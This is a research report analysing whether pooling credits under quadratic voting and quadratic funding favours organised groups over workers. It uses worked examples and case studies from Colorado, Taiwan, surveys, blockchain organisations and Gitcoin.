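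Critics reply that quadratic voting is meant to measure how much people care, and that pooling hides this. When 25 supporters of a night bus pool credits with 75 other people, the ballots show 100 people with a moderate interest in the bus instead of 25 with a strong one. The bus gets twice as many votes, although nobody wants it more than before. Critics compare this to letting some people vote twice under one person, one vote. They also question whether the ability to cooperate should bring extra power, since people may fail to coordinate merely because they speak different languages or have no reason to trust one another.

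Pooling can also be one-sided. A landlord with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on a planning decision. If he presses 20 tenants to each put one credit, or 1 percent of their budget, towards his side, they add 20 votes and triple his total.

The critics are right that pooling credits distorts the comparison between a coalition and everyone else, though it need not distort the balance within the coalition. But this is little reason to prefer one person, one vote, which does not measure strength of feeling and also allows vote trading. Under that rule, 25 people who want a night bus can trade votes with 75 others, making it look as if 100 people want one.

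The Teamsters example involves persuasion as well as exchange. The credits truck drivers spend on civil rights are an honest measure of what they want if they have come to care about the cause, but measure the strength of a bargain if they only want help with their own contracts. One test is whether they would still support the cause if they expected nothing in return. Nobody can tell that from a ballot, and the drivers themselves may not know, since people who begin by trading favours often come to care about each other's causes.

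## Would pooling leave the working class worse off?

An argument that quadratic voting would harm the working class could run like this:

1. Pooling gives more votes to groups that can organise.
2. Business owners and professionals are better organised than most workers.
3. Workers would therefore have less influence than other people with the same number of credits.

No published author appears to make the whole argument. Several writers make parts of it, but none of them says that workers would lose out. Hanson worried on Overcoming Bias that quadratic voting would reward blocs. Goodman and Porter conclude in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?* that it favours political organisation. A contributor to the online discussion *Quadratic voting and collusion* asks why groups should gain power merely because they can cooperate.

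The claim about class comes from a separate debate over whether people should be free to sell ordinary votes. Archer, Engelen and Ivanković (2017), in *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth*, report the philosopher James Stacey Taylor's view that poor people would find it harder to coordinate as sellers than rich people would as buyers. Each poor voter knows that her single vote is unlikely to matter, so she hurries to sell it before the others sell theirs. The poor would all do better by holding out together, but Taylor expects such an agreement to fail because they are numerous and have few resources.

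### When disorganisation costs workers votes

Suppose 1,000 workers have 100 credits each. If they all care about the same issue, they cast 10,000 votes on it whether or not they have an agreement. If a quarter of them care about each of four issues, each issue gets 5,000 votes when they all agree to spread their credits evenly over the four, but only half as many when workers spend credits only on their own issue.

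Whether they lose anything else depends on their opponents. If we add 600 professionals, the ratio of workers to professionals roughly matches the ratio of American adults without a bachelor's degree to those with one. On each of four issues, 250 workers want one result and 150 professionals want the other, and nobody cares about more than one issue.

| Who pools | Workers' votes on each issue | Professionals' votes on each issue | Winners |
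|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,500 | 1,500 | Workers |
| All professionals, no workers | 2,500 | 3,000 | Professionals |
| All professionals, 10% of workers | 2,750 | 3,000 | Professionals |
| All professionals, a third of workers | 3,333 | 3,000 | Workers |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 3,000 | Workers |

The second row illustrates the class argument, since every voter has the same credits and the smaller, organised class wins everything. But workers need much less organisation than professionals do to win. If just over a fifth of workers pool their credits, the workers win on all four issues even against a perfectly organised opposition.

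The result also depends on the workers in this example wanting different things. If all 1,000 cared only about the first issue, they would win it by 10,000 votes to 3,000. Even if the professionals put all their credits into that issue, they would have only 6,000 votes and still lose.

Perfect organisation is unrealistic for either class. If there are *k* issues and a share *s* of a class's members pool, the class gets 1 + *s*(√*k* − 1) times the votes it would get without pooling, provided the members who pool are spread evenly over the issues. The table uses this formula to show what share of the professionals would have to pool to win.

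| Number of contested issues | Share needed if no workers pool | Share needed if 10% of workers pool |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 83% |
| 9 | 33% | 50% |
| 25 | 17% | 33% |
| 100 | 7% | 24% |

On a short ballot, the professionals would need discipline that hardly any voluntary body achieves. The American Medical Association, for example, has only a minority of American doctors as members. A modest organised minority could be enough on a long ballot, so the class argument is stronger for a scheme in which people spread credits over dozens of decisions a year than for a single ballot with a few questions.

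One person, one vote would not necessarily protect the workers. If people voted only on the issues they cared about, 600 professionals who supported one another's positions would outvote the 250 workers on each issue. They would be safer if the other 750 workers mildly preferred the same side and voted.

### Who is organised?

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard explanation of why some interests organise and others do not. In a small group, each member may gain enough from a joint effort to contribute even if others hold back. In a large group, each member's contribution makes little difference and she benefits whether or not she contributes, so most people leave the work to others. Olson thought business had an advantage because many industries consist of a few large firms. Workers are far more numerous, and he argued that unions had overcome this problem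 largely by making membership compulsory or by offering benefits only to members.

In *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012), Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady classified thousands of organisations active in US national politics. About half represented business, about 1 percent were unions, and fewer than 1 percent represented or served the poor. Professionals often had an association for their own occupation, while people in unskilled jobs had almost nothing except unions.

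These counts exaggerate how much business would gain from pooling credits, because credits belong to people, not organisations. A union with a million members and a company with one lobbyist each count as one organisation, but the union's members have 100 million credits and the company has none. Olson's small groups would also have few credits to pool. The heads of ten steel firms might easily agree on a common plan, but together they would have 1,000 credits, the same as any ten of their employees.

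A business association whose members all want the same tax cut would gain nothing by pooling, whereas a union whose members have different priorities, such as bus drivers and librarians, might gain a good deal. Under equal credits, the professional middle class is a more serious rival to workers than business owners are, because it has both large numbers and many associations.

Only 10 percent of American workers belonged to a union in 2025, even though membership grew by 411,000 that year, the largest rise since 2008 (Manzo and Bruno, 2026, *The State of the Unions 2026*). In the 1950s, more than a third of private-sector workers did, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The case for tripling union membership*. In the four-issue example, a third of the workers is enough to hold off a perfectly organised opposition, but a tenth is too few.

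Union membership also varies in the way Olson's theory predicts. So-called right-to-work laws let employees refuse to pay anything to the union that bargains for them. Manzo and Bruno put membership at 5 percent in states with such laws and 14 percent in other states. The laws may not explain the whole gap, since they are easier to pass where unions are already weak.

Union membership is low, but many more workers want to join. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unions are extremely popular* estimates that 56 million would join a union if they could. Together with existing members, they would make up nearly half of all American employees. The estimate may be too high, because the institute campaigns for stronger unions and saying yes in a survey takes less commitment than joining, but even a fraction of that number would change the result in the example.

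Unions seem to make representation more equal under the present rules. In *Reducing Unequal Representation* (2021), Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller compared votes in the US House of Representatives with the opinions of rich and poor constituents. Where union membership was one standard deviation higher, legislators were about six to eight percentage points more responsive to the poor. In strongly unionised districts, they responded about equally to rich and poor. This supports the claim that workers lose influence when they lack organisation. However, unions get these results by lobbying, endorsing candidates and getting people to vote, and they may not be as good at directing credits.

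Members do not always follow their union's advice. Most large American unions endorsed the Democratic candidate for president in 2024, but exit polls suggest that only a little over half of voters in union households backed her. If half of a union's members ignore its recommended ballot, a membership of 10 percent works like one of 5 percent.

### Do workers want different things?

The less often two random members of a class share a priority, the more votes the class gives up by not pooling. The surveys that come closest to measuring this ask people to name the country's most important problem. When Gallup asked Americans this from 2022 to 2024, no problem drew as many as 30 percent of answers. A class with answers this scattered would gain a lot from pooling, but less than the answers suggest, because people care about more than the one problem they name. Someone who names immigration may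 care almost as much about prices and would spend credits on both. Two workers who name immigration may also want opposite policies.

The very rich may be more united. Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area for *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013). About a third named budget deficits or government spending as the most important problem, and only about one in ten named unemployment. If a third of a group shares one priority, at least one in nine random pairs will have the same priority, so by the general rule pooling could at most triple the group's votes. The sample is too small and local to settle how the rich differ from everyone else, but the results suggest they can cast many votes in the same direction without coordinating.

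Posner and Weyl reply that rich people are often on both sides of an issue, as they were over climate policy in California, and so have little influence as a group. But in a footnote they cite the Chicago study as evidence that the wealthiest Americans tend to be on the same side.

Workers' priorities already get less attention than those of richer people. In *Government's Unequal Attentiveness to Citizens' Political Priorities* (2017), Patrick Flavin and William Franko compared survey answers with the bills that American state legislators introduced. They found that legislators were less likely to act on an issue if poorer people prioritised it than if richer people did. Quadratic voting might help, since a worker could spend most of her credits on an issue that legislators neglect, if it reached the ballot.

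Surveys of this kind show that priorities differ between classes, but the class argument also depends on whether priorities vary more within one class than another. A better test would be to give people from each class a budget of credits and measure how much the ballots within each class overlap. Until someone does this, the claim that workers in particular would lose votes by not pooling is a guess.

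Workers can sometimes defend themselves without an agreement, because people who want different things may dislike the same alternative. A commenter in *Quadratic voting and collusion* imagines a vote to choose one food for everybody. Three groups, each a fifth of the voters, want apples, bananas and cherries respectively, but cannot coordinate because they have no common language. The other two-fifths want yams or zucchini and do coordinate. All the fruit lovers prefer any fruit to any vegetable, so they vote against both vegetables as well as for their own favourite, and a fruit wins. The commenter found these ballots by trial and error, so the vegetable lovers might have a better strategy. But voting this way would also protect workers who want different things and all oppose a cut in the minimum wage.

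### Unions as pools

Goodman and Porter count labour unions among the organised interests that would gain from quadratic voting and may already have too much influence. They give no evidence that unions are too powerful, and this is doubtful in the United States today, where 10 percent of workers are union members. But they have good reason to think unions could use quadratic voting well.

A union already has most of what a pool needs. It has many members with equal credits, a way to reach them, elected leaders who can negotiate, and a habit of mutual support. It also recruits by workplace or trade instead of by political cause, so its members are likely to care about different issues. (Some proposed safeguards against collusion would reduce the weight of votes from people with such ties.)

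Being numerous helps organised workers even more when votes cost money. Suppose a new law would cost 10,000 workers $100 each and earn 20 company owners $1 million each. Suppose also that each extra vote changes the law's chance of passing by one in a million.

| | Votes if members act separately | Votes if members act jointly | Cost per member if they act jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 workers | 0.5 | 5,000 | $0.25 |
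| 20 owners | 10 | 200 | $100 |

If neither side organises, the owners win by twenty to one, which matches their total stakes of $20 million against $1 million. If both organise, the workers win by twenty-five to one, because joint action multiplies each side's votes by its number of members. The union wins even though the law would harm its members far less than it would benefit the owners. Workers without a union would therefore have almost no influence, while a union that could collect 25 cents per member would win easily.

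Pooling could benefit unions without benefiting the working class as a whole. The four groups of residents who pooled to defeat larger, separate sets of opponents could be four unionised trades, and their opponents could be non-union workers. Manzo and Bruno report that 19 percent of Black workers in Illinois belong to unions, compared with 12 percent of white workers and 13 percent of Hispanic workers. Pooling through unions there would help Black workers more than others, but the great majority of workers in every group are outside unions and could lose to their own colleagues.

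### Can the rich use the money version against the poor?

Posner and Weyl argue that rich people could not use quadratic voting to take money from the poor. They imagine a scheme that takes $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gives $50 to everyone in the richest 1 percent. A rich person would pay at most $49 to get this passed, which buys seven votes. The poorer half could defeat the scheme if each person in it spent 25 cents on half a vote.

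This comparison assumes that poor people would spend a quarter of what they stand to lose, but voters who act separately would spend much less. In a city of a million adults where one more vote shifts the probability of the result by one in a thousand, each of the 500,000 poorer people would buy 0.0005 votes and each of the 10,000 richest would buy 0.025. Both sides would have 250 votes, because the scheme only transfers money and so the total gain equals the total loss.

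A little organisation among the rich would break the tie. If 100 of them act in their joint interest, each buys 2.5 votes for $6.25, and votes for the scheme rise from 250 to about 498. The poorer half could match this by doubling their purchases for a tiny fraction of a cent each, but hundreds of thousands of people would have to do it. Posner and Weyl's conclusion that such schemes never prevail therefore depends on the rich being no better organised than the poor.

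Posner and Weyl also rely on the rising price of votes to restrain wealthy individuals. To outvote 1,000 poor people who had spent $1 each, a rich person would have to spend more than $1 million. If Silvio Berlusconi, the billionaire and three-time prime minister of Italy, had spent €2.5 billion, about half his fortune, he would have bought only 50,000 votes, less than 0.2 percent of those cast in an Italian general election.

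Neither limit holds if the rich person can buy votes in other people's names. With 100 helpers, matching 1,000 votes costs $10,000 instead of $1 million. If Berlusconi had divided his €2.5 billion equally among 50,000 supporters, they could have bought about 11 million votes, nearly a third of the number cast. Posner and Weyl say buying votes through proxies would have to remain illegal.

Their other defence is that the rich would at least have to pay, and that poor people who do not vote would still receive a share of the money. They also compare quadratic voting with existing politics, in which wealthy people already buy influence through lobbying and donations. The comparison is reasonable, but people could still lobby and donate under quadratic voting.

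### Money for persuasion

Goodman and Porter develop this last point. Each additional vote costs a supporter more than the one before, so at some point paying to persuade others becomes a better use of money than buying more votes.

Suppose $20 of advertising brings in one vote from someone else. A supporter should then buy about ten votes of her own, because the tenth costs $19 and the eleventh $21, and spend everything else on advertising. With $10,000, she could buy 100 votes in her own name. Alternatively, she could buy 10 for $100 and use the remaining $9,900 to attract 495 more, if the advertising kept working equally well. (Goodman and Porter assume that it becomes less effective as spending rises, so the true number would be lower.)

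Every wealthy supporter faces the same choice, so they all buy the same number of votes and spend the rest on persuasion. Goodman and Porter point out that this looks exactly like collusion, although nobody has agreed to anything and no law against vote buying would apply. Poorer supporters, who cannot afford ten votes, have nothing left for advertising.

Posner and Weyl expect quadratic voting to weaken this kind of influence. Campaigns now chase swing voters, who care little and can change sides after seeing a few advertisements. Under quadratic voting, these people would buy few votes, so Posner and Weyl think campaigners would turn to passionate voters, who may listen more carefully to reasons. But when votes cost money, convincing someone that a result is worth $100 more to her adds the same number of votes however much she cared beforehand. Campaigners would therefore prefer passionate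 voters only if an advertisement raised everyone's stake by the same percentage.

With credits, campaigners would have good reason to target people who hardly care about an issue, because those people have yet to cast their first votes on it, which take the fewest credits. Persuading 100 people to spend one credit each yields as many votes as ten devoted supporters who each spend a full budget of 100. Richer groups can therefore still gain a large advantage when everyone has equal credits, since nothing limits how much money they spend asking people to use them. Unions can ask cheaply too, because members may trust them more than an advertisement, but most workers do not have a union.

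### The cost of turning out

Voting takes time, and Goodman and Porter argue that this also favours people with a lot at stake. They return to their 200 opponents with $1.01 each at stake, this time facing only the one supporter who would gain $100. If voting takes no time or effort, the opponents win by 4.04 votes to 2.

Goodman and Porter then suppose that voting costs each person $1 in time and trouble. They subtract this from each person's stake, which leaves each opponent with only a cent at stake. Together the opponents buy 0.04 votes, while the supporter buys 1.98 and wins. They say that under one person, one vote, the opponents would still turn out for that cent, and the proposal would fail.

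This calculation treats the two kinds of cost wrongly. The trouble of going to vote affects whether a person votes, but does not change how many votes she wants once she gets there. It also treats each opponent as if her vote were certain to save her $1.01, when it has only a 1 in 25 chance of doing so. Here are the corrected gains from turning out, before subtracting the trouble:

| | Quadratic voting | One person, one vote |
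|---|---|---|
| Each opponent | 0.04 cents | 4 cents |
| The supporter | $4 | $4 |

If voting costs $1, the opponents stay at home under both rules and the supporter wins alone, so the example does not show that quadratic voting is worse. It does show this if voting costs less, such as one cent, because the opponents then turn out under one person, one vote and win by 200 to 1, but stay at home under quadratic voting and lose by 2 to 0. Goodman and Porter are right that the money version discourages people with small stakes more, because they gain very little from the small fraction of a vote they would buy.

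This problem is milder with credits, since anyone who turns out has a whole budget to use, but class differences in turnout would still matter. In the example with 1,000 workers and 600 professionals, suppose 60 percent of the workers and 80 percent of the professionals vote, close to the gap between Americans without and with degrees in recent presidential elections. If nobody pools, the workers still win each of the four issues by 1,500 votes to 1,200. But the professionals now need only a quarter of their voters to pool, instead of two-thirds.

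Unions can narrow the gap by reminding members to vote, and employers can affect it too. Goodman and Porter mention that a company may give its staff paid time off to vote against something it opposes. If the company also suggests how to vote, it can benefit from its workers' credits without having any of its own.

### Selling credits for cash

Equal budgets stop protecting poorer voters if people can sell their credits. Suppose a buyer pays people $50 each to put all 100 of their credits into his issue. Each seller gives him 10 votes, so 50 sellers bring him 500 votes for $2,500, and 100 sellers bring 1,000 for $5,000. His votes rise in proportion to his spending, as they would if votes had a flat price.

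He could pay much less by buying a few credits from each of many people. A voter who spends 99 credits on her favourite issue instead of 100 casts about 9.95 votes instead of 10. If the 10 votes are worth $50 to her, the one credit is worth about 25 cents.

| How the buyer gets 1,000 votes | Sellers | Credits from each | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budgets | 100 | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
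| One credit each | 1,000 | 1 | $0.25 | $250 |

The cheaper plan requires the buyer to approach ten times as many people and check what each of them did, and any of them might report him. It would suit someone who already has regular dealings with many voters, such as a large employer, a landlord or a local party boss.

The sellers would mostly be poor. *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* lists this as the plutocracy objection to vote markets, which is that rich people can better afford to buy votes and poor people have more reason to sell them. Archer and colleagues think no vote market can escape this objection and still deliver the benefits its defenders promise. They cite an earlier argument by Archer and Alan Wilson that if a government gave every citizen an equal sum to spend on other people's votes, the poor would still be more likely to sell, because the same payment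 matters more to them.

Taylor tried to answer the objection with strict rules. He imagined a society of 30 poor people with $10,000 each, 60 middle-class people with $500,000 each and 10 rich people with $100 million each. He priced each vote in proportion to its owner's wealth, at $1, $50 or $10,000, and required buyers to take votes from all three classes in a fixed package of ten. Archer and colleagues calculate that one package would cost $10,303, more than a poor person owns, while a rich person could buy every vote for about a thousandth of her wealth.

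Taylor also required competing buyers to have equal budgets. Archer and colleagues reply that if all the poor and middle-class people gave half their wealth to one party, three rich people could match the total by giving about half of theirs. Their total for the poor and middle-class people is ten times too high, so they understate their case. Those 90 people would raise about $15 million, which one rich person could match with 15 percent of her fortune.

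Workers' numbers alone might not protect them in such a market. *Democracy Undone* analyses a market in ordinary votes where the person who cares most on each side tries to buy control, as in the experiment with individual traders. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, however small the minority is. These results may not carry over exactly to credits, but a group that relies on its numbers has an obvious reason to oppose a market.

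Jeffers (2022) argues in *Impartiality and democracy* that credit systems avoid this objection entirely. Voters trade influence on one issue for influence on another and never receive money, so poor voters cannot sell their influence to rich ones. Jeffers adds that because the poor outnumber the rich, they should be at no greater disadvantage than under one person, one vote.

Jeffers disagrees with Archer and colleagues less than it seems, because Jeffers describes a system in which nobody can turn credits into cash, while Archer and colleagues describe markets in which people can. If a ban on sales works, Jeffers is right that poor voters have no special reason to give up their credits. If people can prove how they voted and buyers can reach them, a formal ban will not remove the incentive to sell. The fairness of equal credits therefore depends partly on how well the ballot keeps votes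 secret.

Jeffers's point about numbers is weaker, because it leaves out pooling. A majority that votes separately can lose to an organised minority with the same credits per person, as the 1,000 workers did. Jeffers could reply that poor people can pool their credits too, but they would have to organise first.

### Small costs and difficult choices

Jeffers criticises credits for a different reason, fearing that each issue would fall to the people with the most direct interest in it and that small effects on a wide public would count for less. This bears on class, although Jeffers does not apply it that way. Jeffers's example is a ballot with ten proposals, one of which would tax electronic cigarettes and spend the revenue on health programmes. Smokers, sellers, health workers and worried parents would put many of their credits into it. Most other people would save theirs for issues closer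 to home, even if they had sensible views about the tax.

Many costs that fall on working people are of this kind, such as a slight rise in the price of food that greatly benefits a few producers. But in Jeffers's example, every vote costs the same. With a quadratic price, the first vote on the tax costs one credit, so a person who cares only a little can still cast it. Quadratic voting should therefore protect widespread, mild interests better than the system Jeffers describes.

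The difficulty of the ballot could still disadvantage some voters. Hasen (2019), in *QV or Not QV?*, doubts that people could make the trade-offs that credits require, especially when politics is polarised and disinformation is common. He also thinks it undesirable to make people give up influence on one public question to gain it on another. To divide credits well, a voter needs to know something about every issue on the ballot, and perhaps about later issues too. People who work long hours would find this harder, and so might people with less schooling.

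Workers would lose little from small mistakes in allocating their credits, but much more from large ones. If a voter's ideal ballot has 8 votes on one issue and 6 on another, swapping the two loses only 4 percent of the ballot's value. But a voter who cares about one issue out of ten and spreads her credits evenly casts about 3.2 votes on it instead of 10. A union or party could prevent most such errors by publishing a recommended ballot, which would give its members another advantage over workers who don't belong to one.

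Hasen would prefer to keep the ballot simple and use quadratic voting to distribute public money for election campaigns through vouchers. This would address the unequal spending on persuasion that worries Goodman and Porter. Organised groups would still have an advantage, since people could pool vouchers just as they could pool credits.

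## What has happened where quadratic voting has been used?

Legislators, city residents, survey panels and blockchain organisations have tried quadratic voting, usually with credits instead of money. The main published accounts describe turnout, rankings and winners, but do not mention any check for whether voters pooled their credits.

Nobody can tell from ballots alone whether a library supporter who votes for a bus line has made a deal or wants better buses. An investigator would also need to know what voters wanted before they talked to one another, or what they said in those conversations.

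### Colorado's legislators

In spring 2019, the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank bills competing for limited funding. Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that 41 members each had 100 credits to spread over 107 bills. About $40 million was available, and by April the waiting bills would have cost more than $120 million, according to The Colorado Sun (2019). Members voted anonymously by computer and could do so from their own offices.

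A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin. Nobody spent all 100 credits on one bill, and many members spread their votes thinly. Both pooling and honest voting by people who like many bills would produce thin spreading.

Members could strengthen their preferences by pooling credits, although Chris Hansen, the representative who ran the experiment, told The Colorado Sun that "you couldn't go whisper in somebody's ear and have your preferences be stronger". If five members had different favourite bills, each could use 80 credits to cast 4 votes on all five. Every bill would then get 20 votes, twice what its sponsor could give it alone.

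The members were well placed to make such deals because they knew one another and, as Hansen acknowledged, went on lobbying each other. In earlier years, when members picked which bills to fund, they had backed their own and formed alliances. They also seem to have voted strategically under quadratic voting. Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and tax refunds, got relatively few votes, and Hansen believes members saved their credits because they knew the leadership would fund both anyway.

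Party leaders made the final choices, which reduced the reward for pooling. They funded some low-ranked bills and trimmed the cost of others, so that more than 40 received money. Someone with the 41 anonymous ballots could have checked whether several backed the same unlikely combination of minor bills, but neither newspaper mentions that anyone did. The poll therefore gives no evidence for or against pooling.

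RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes quadratic voting polls of the state's House and Senate Democrats in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Senate Republicans also held one in 2022. RadicalxChange is a foundation that promotes quadratic voting, and it supplied the software. The 2021 polls covered more than 80 bills and $50 million, and were anonymous and non-binding. Many of the same people vote each spring, so Colorado is a promising place to look for lasting agreements between voters. An investigator could ask members in private how much they care about each bill, then compare the answers with their ballots.

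### Taiwan's public vote

Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon is a yearly competition for technology projects that address public problems. It adopted quadratic voting in 2019 so that the results would better reflect what people need, according to *"Quadratic Voting" and "Common Ownership Self-Assessed Tax"* (Tang and Peng, 2019). In 2021, almost 12,000 people voted online on 164 proposals, and five teams won the domestic competition (Taiwan's Presidential Office, *President Tsai attends Presidential Hackathon award ceremony*, 2021).

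The official voting guide, Presidential Hackathon's *民眾平方投票說明* (2021), gave each citizen 99 points. Voters had to verify their identity, and they could change their ballots at any time between 2 and 6 August. (The guide prints the price list backwards, with two points buying four votes.)

A budget of 99 points makes one kind of pooling unusually easy. Nine votes for a favourite team use 81 points, leaving 18, one short of the 19 needed for a tenth vote. A supporter can therefore use 16 of those points to give another team 4 votes without taking any from her own. If two teams have equally many supporters, and they all do this for each other's team, each team gets 13 votes per supporter instead of 9. If they all split their points evenly between the two teams, each team would get 14.

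A supporter who broke this agreement would not gain any extra votes for her own team, so she lacks the usual incentive to cheat. Her only remaining reason to break it is that the other team is a rival. That matters less early in the contest, when 164 teams are competing for 20 places and two allied teams can both get through.

*When We Wish Together We Accomplish Together*, from PDIS, the government's digital innovation unit, says that one or two points, or even tenths of a point, often determined which teams reached the top 20 and the top 10. These were points in the competition's overall score, so how much organised supporters could help a team depended on how heavily the public vote counted in that score.

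Voters logged in with verified accounts and the system stored their ballots, so the organisers could have checked whether supporters of two teams systematically voted for each other's teams. The Presidential Office's account mentions no such check, so Taiwan's experience leaves the question open too.

### Surveys of strangers

Respondents to the largest of these surveys had almost no opportunity to pool credits. In February 2016, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017, *Quadratic voting in the wild*) gave 2,103 Americans from an online panel 100 hypothetical credits each to spend for or against ten policies, including a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. About half had first answered the same questions on a seven-point scale. Nothing depended on the result, and the respondents had no reason to contact one another.

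With quadratic voting, people revised their votes about five times on average, compared with once on the ordinary scale, and gave fewer extreme answers. They filled in their ballots alone, so pooling did not cause this pattern. A similar pattern in a real referendum would be harder to interpret, because pooling would also move votes towards the middle.

The survey also recorded income and education, so researchers could use it to compare how much ballots overlap within each class, a test the class argument still lacks. But Quarfoot and colleagues were comparing survey methods, not classes, and the ten policies researchers chose may not include the ones that divide workers most.

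Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, attached a small stake to the result. In May 2016 they recruited Californians online and had 313 of them vote on four propositions then being prepared for the state ballot. The researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting each proposition that passed. They replaced credits with a choice of four ballots:

| Ballot | Propositions voted on | Weight of each vote |
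|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 |
| Red | 1 | 2 |

Forty percent of participants chose the red ballot and put everything into one proposition. Two such people with different favourites could both switch to yellow and, between them, give each favourite a weight of 3 instead of 2.

A single pact of this kind could have changed a result. A measure requiring police to report undocumented immigrants failed by 124.6 to 124.4. Suppose one of its supporters had cast a red ballot for it and another participant had cast a red ballot for bilingual education. If both had instead cast yellow ballots for both measures, the immigration measure's total would have risen by 1 and it would have passed.

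The participants voted separately online, so such a pact was unlikely. Casella and Sanchez then simulated 10,000 elections by drawing people at random from their sample, assuming that each person's preferences were independent of everyone else's. Quadratic voting produced at least one minority victory in about 30 percent of these elections. On a scale where random decisions score 0 and the best possible decisions score 100, quadratic voting averaged 98 and majority voting 95. But in 31 percent of the elections with a minority victory, the overall result was worse than under majority voting.

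These figures apply to an electorate without organised groups. The simulations drew people one at a time, which would separate any partners who had made a deal, so they could not show how pooling credits affects the results.

The design would suit a study of pooling, though. Before voting, each participant divided 100 points among the propositions to show how much each one mattered. If a future study let some participants talk between the two steps and kept others apart, researchers could see whether the first group shifted votes towards issues to which they had given few points. The researchers would still have to work out whether people had made deals or changed their minds.

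### Blockchain organisations

Optimism used quadratic voting in the first of its funding rounds for software projects. It switched to averaging voters' allocations in the second and to versions of the median in the third and fourth, according to Yu and colleagues. Optimism chose its voters, so nobody could gain votes by opening extra accounts, and any manipulation would have required separate people to act together. The evidence for such manipulation comes from simulations by Yu and colleagues, who did not look for collusion in the actual votes.

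Blockchain organisations use the name "quadratic voting" for several different rules. Kovalchuk and colleagues distinguish three, in which a member's coins determine her votes. Pooling affects them very differently. The last column applies this report's earlier reasoning to four members who have equal holdings and each care about a different proposal:

| How coins become votes | Example: 100 coins | Pooling gain for four members |
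|---|---|---|
| Take the square root of the holding, then divide the votes | 10 votes to share among proposals | 1 |
| Divide the coins, then take square roots | 5 votes on each of four proposals | 2 |
| Take the square root of the holding and cast it in full on every proposal | 10 votes on each proposal | 4 |

The second rule works like voting with credits. Under the first, a member gets no more votes by spreading them across proposals, so members with different priorities gain nothing by pooling. Under the third, a member can support an ally's proposal without taking votes away from her own, as she can under one person, one vote. A finding about collusion under one rule may therefore not apply to the others.

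Kovalchuk and colleagues say that quadratic voting encourages people to make mutually beneficial agreements before a vote, but warn that large holders can use such agreements to keep their disproportionate influence. They cite a 2024 study by Tamai and Kasahara, which found that quadratic voting resists collusion less well than voting at a flat price. This finding agrees with the formula for the pooling gain, which is 1 at a flat price.

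Quadratic voting can also work badly when voters don't coordinate. In *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (*Management Science*), Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas (2025) study a different kind of decision, in which voters all want the right answer but differ in how likely they are to know it. Each voter chooses how many votes to buy without consulting the others. Under these conditions, quadratic voting can do worse than selling votes at a flat price, because the rising price discourages well-informed people from using what they know.

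In an example built on their model, the right decision is worth 20 to each of two voters. The expert picks the right option 90 percent of the time and her colleague 75 percent. A tie always leads to the wrong option. If the colleague has bought one vote, the expert needs two to overrule him. Overruling him would raise the chance of a right decision by 15 percentage points, which is worth 3 to her. Two votes cost 2 at a flat price, so she buys them. They cost 4 under quadratic voting, so she leaves the decision to her less reliable colleague.

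If the expert and the colleague could talk, they would agree that only the expert should vote. Neither would want to break the agreement, because a wrong decision would be more likely if the colleague voted, and there would be a tie if the expert didn't. Coordination harms nobody here. The worry about organised groups applies when voters want different outcomes, and many votes in blockchain organisations involve both conflicting interests and differences in knowledge.

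### Matching money and Gitcoin

Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* defines a project's total funding as the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one person gives $100, the total is $100 and the project gets no match. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the total is $10,000, of which $9,900 is matching money. In practice the matching fund is usually too small to pay every match in full, so each project receives a share of the fund in proportion to its calculated match.

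Squaring the total makes pooling more profitable than it is in a vote. Suppose two project teams each have ten members with $10 apiece to donate.

| | Donors per project | Donations per project | Match before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team supports its own project | 10 | $100 | $900 |
| Every member gives $5 to each project | 20 | $100 | $1,900 |

In a vote with credits, this exchange would raise each side's votes by 41 percent. Here it doubles each project's total entitlement, including donations, from $1,000 to $2,000. With *k* equal teams, pooling multiplies votes by √*k* but this total by *k*.

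Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has run many such rounds, usually with a pot of between $50,000 and $200,000 each. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, interviewed eight volunteers who had helped manage rounds. Six said the formula rewarded the most popular projects disproportionately, and several called it a popularity contest. One said that a project with many friends could "slightly farm the mechanism in some ways by having an active supporter base".

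The interviewers had asked only what people liked and disliked, so the six raised the problem unprompted. But eight people's impressions cannot show how much money coordinated donors moved. Some of what the managers described was also not coordination. One said that donors have no time to read every proposal and may give to whichever project they remember. Weyl and his co-authors designed the formula that Gitcoin now mostly uses instead, so they had an interest in finding faults with the old one. However, they interviewed only people who did not work for Gitcoin and whom they had not consulted about the design.

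Miller and colleagues also explain why friendship alone can distort the result, even if nobody makes a deal or lies. Quadratic funding gives each project the right amount if donors consider only their own benefit. When donors also care about one another, they give more, and the formula counts some benefits more than once. The project then receives extra funding, each dollar of which is worth less than a dollar to the people who use the project.

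When the matching pot is fixed, the excess comes out of other projects' matches. Suppose two projects in a $100,000 round each have 100 donors who give $10, so each project gets $50,000 in matching money. Then 100 friends of the second project's developer give it $1 each, although they will never use the software. Their $100 shifts about $13,500 of matching money to the second project, raising its match to about $63,500 and cutting the other project's to about $36,500.

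The incentive to coordinate is therefore stronger than in an ordinary vote. Almost every extra donor brings a project more money, whereas extra votes matter only if they change who wins. The friends also give up very little, while a voter who spends from a fixed budget of credits has fewer left for other issues. And because the reward is cash, unlike a bus line won in a vote, a dishonest project could use it to repay its donors, who would then risk nothing by taking part.

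### Many people or many accounts?

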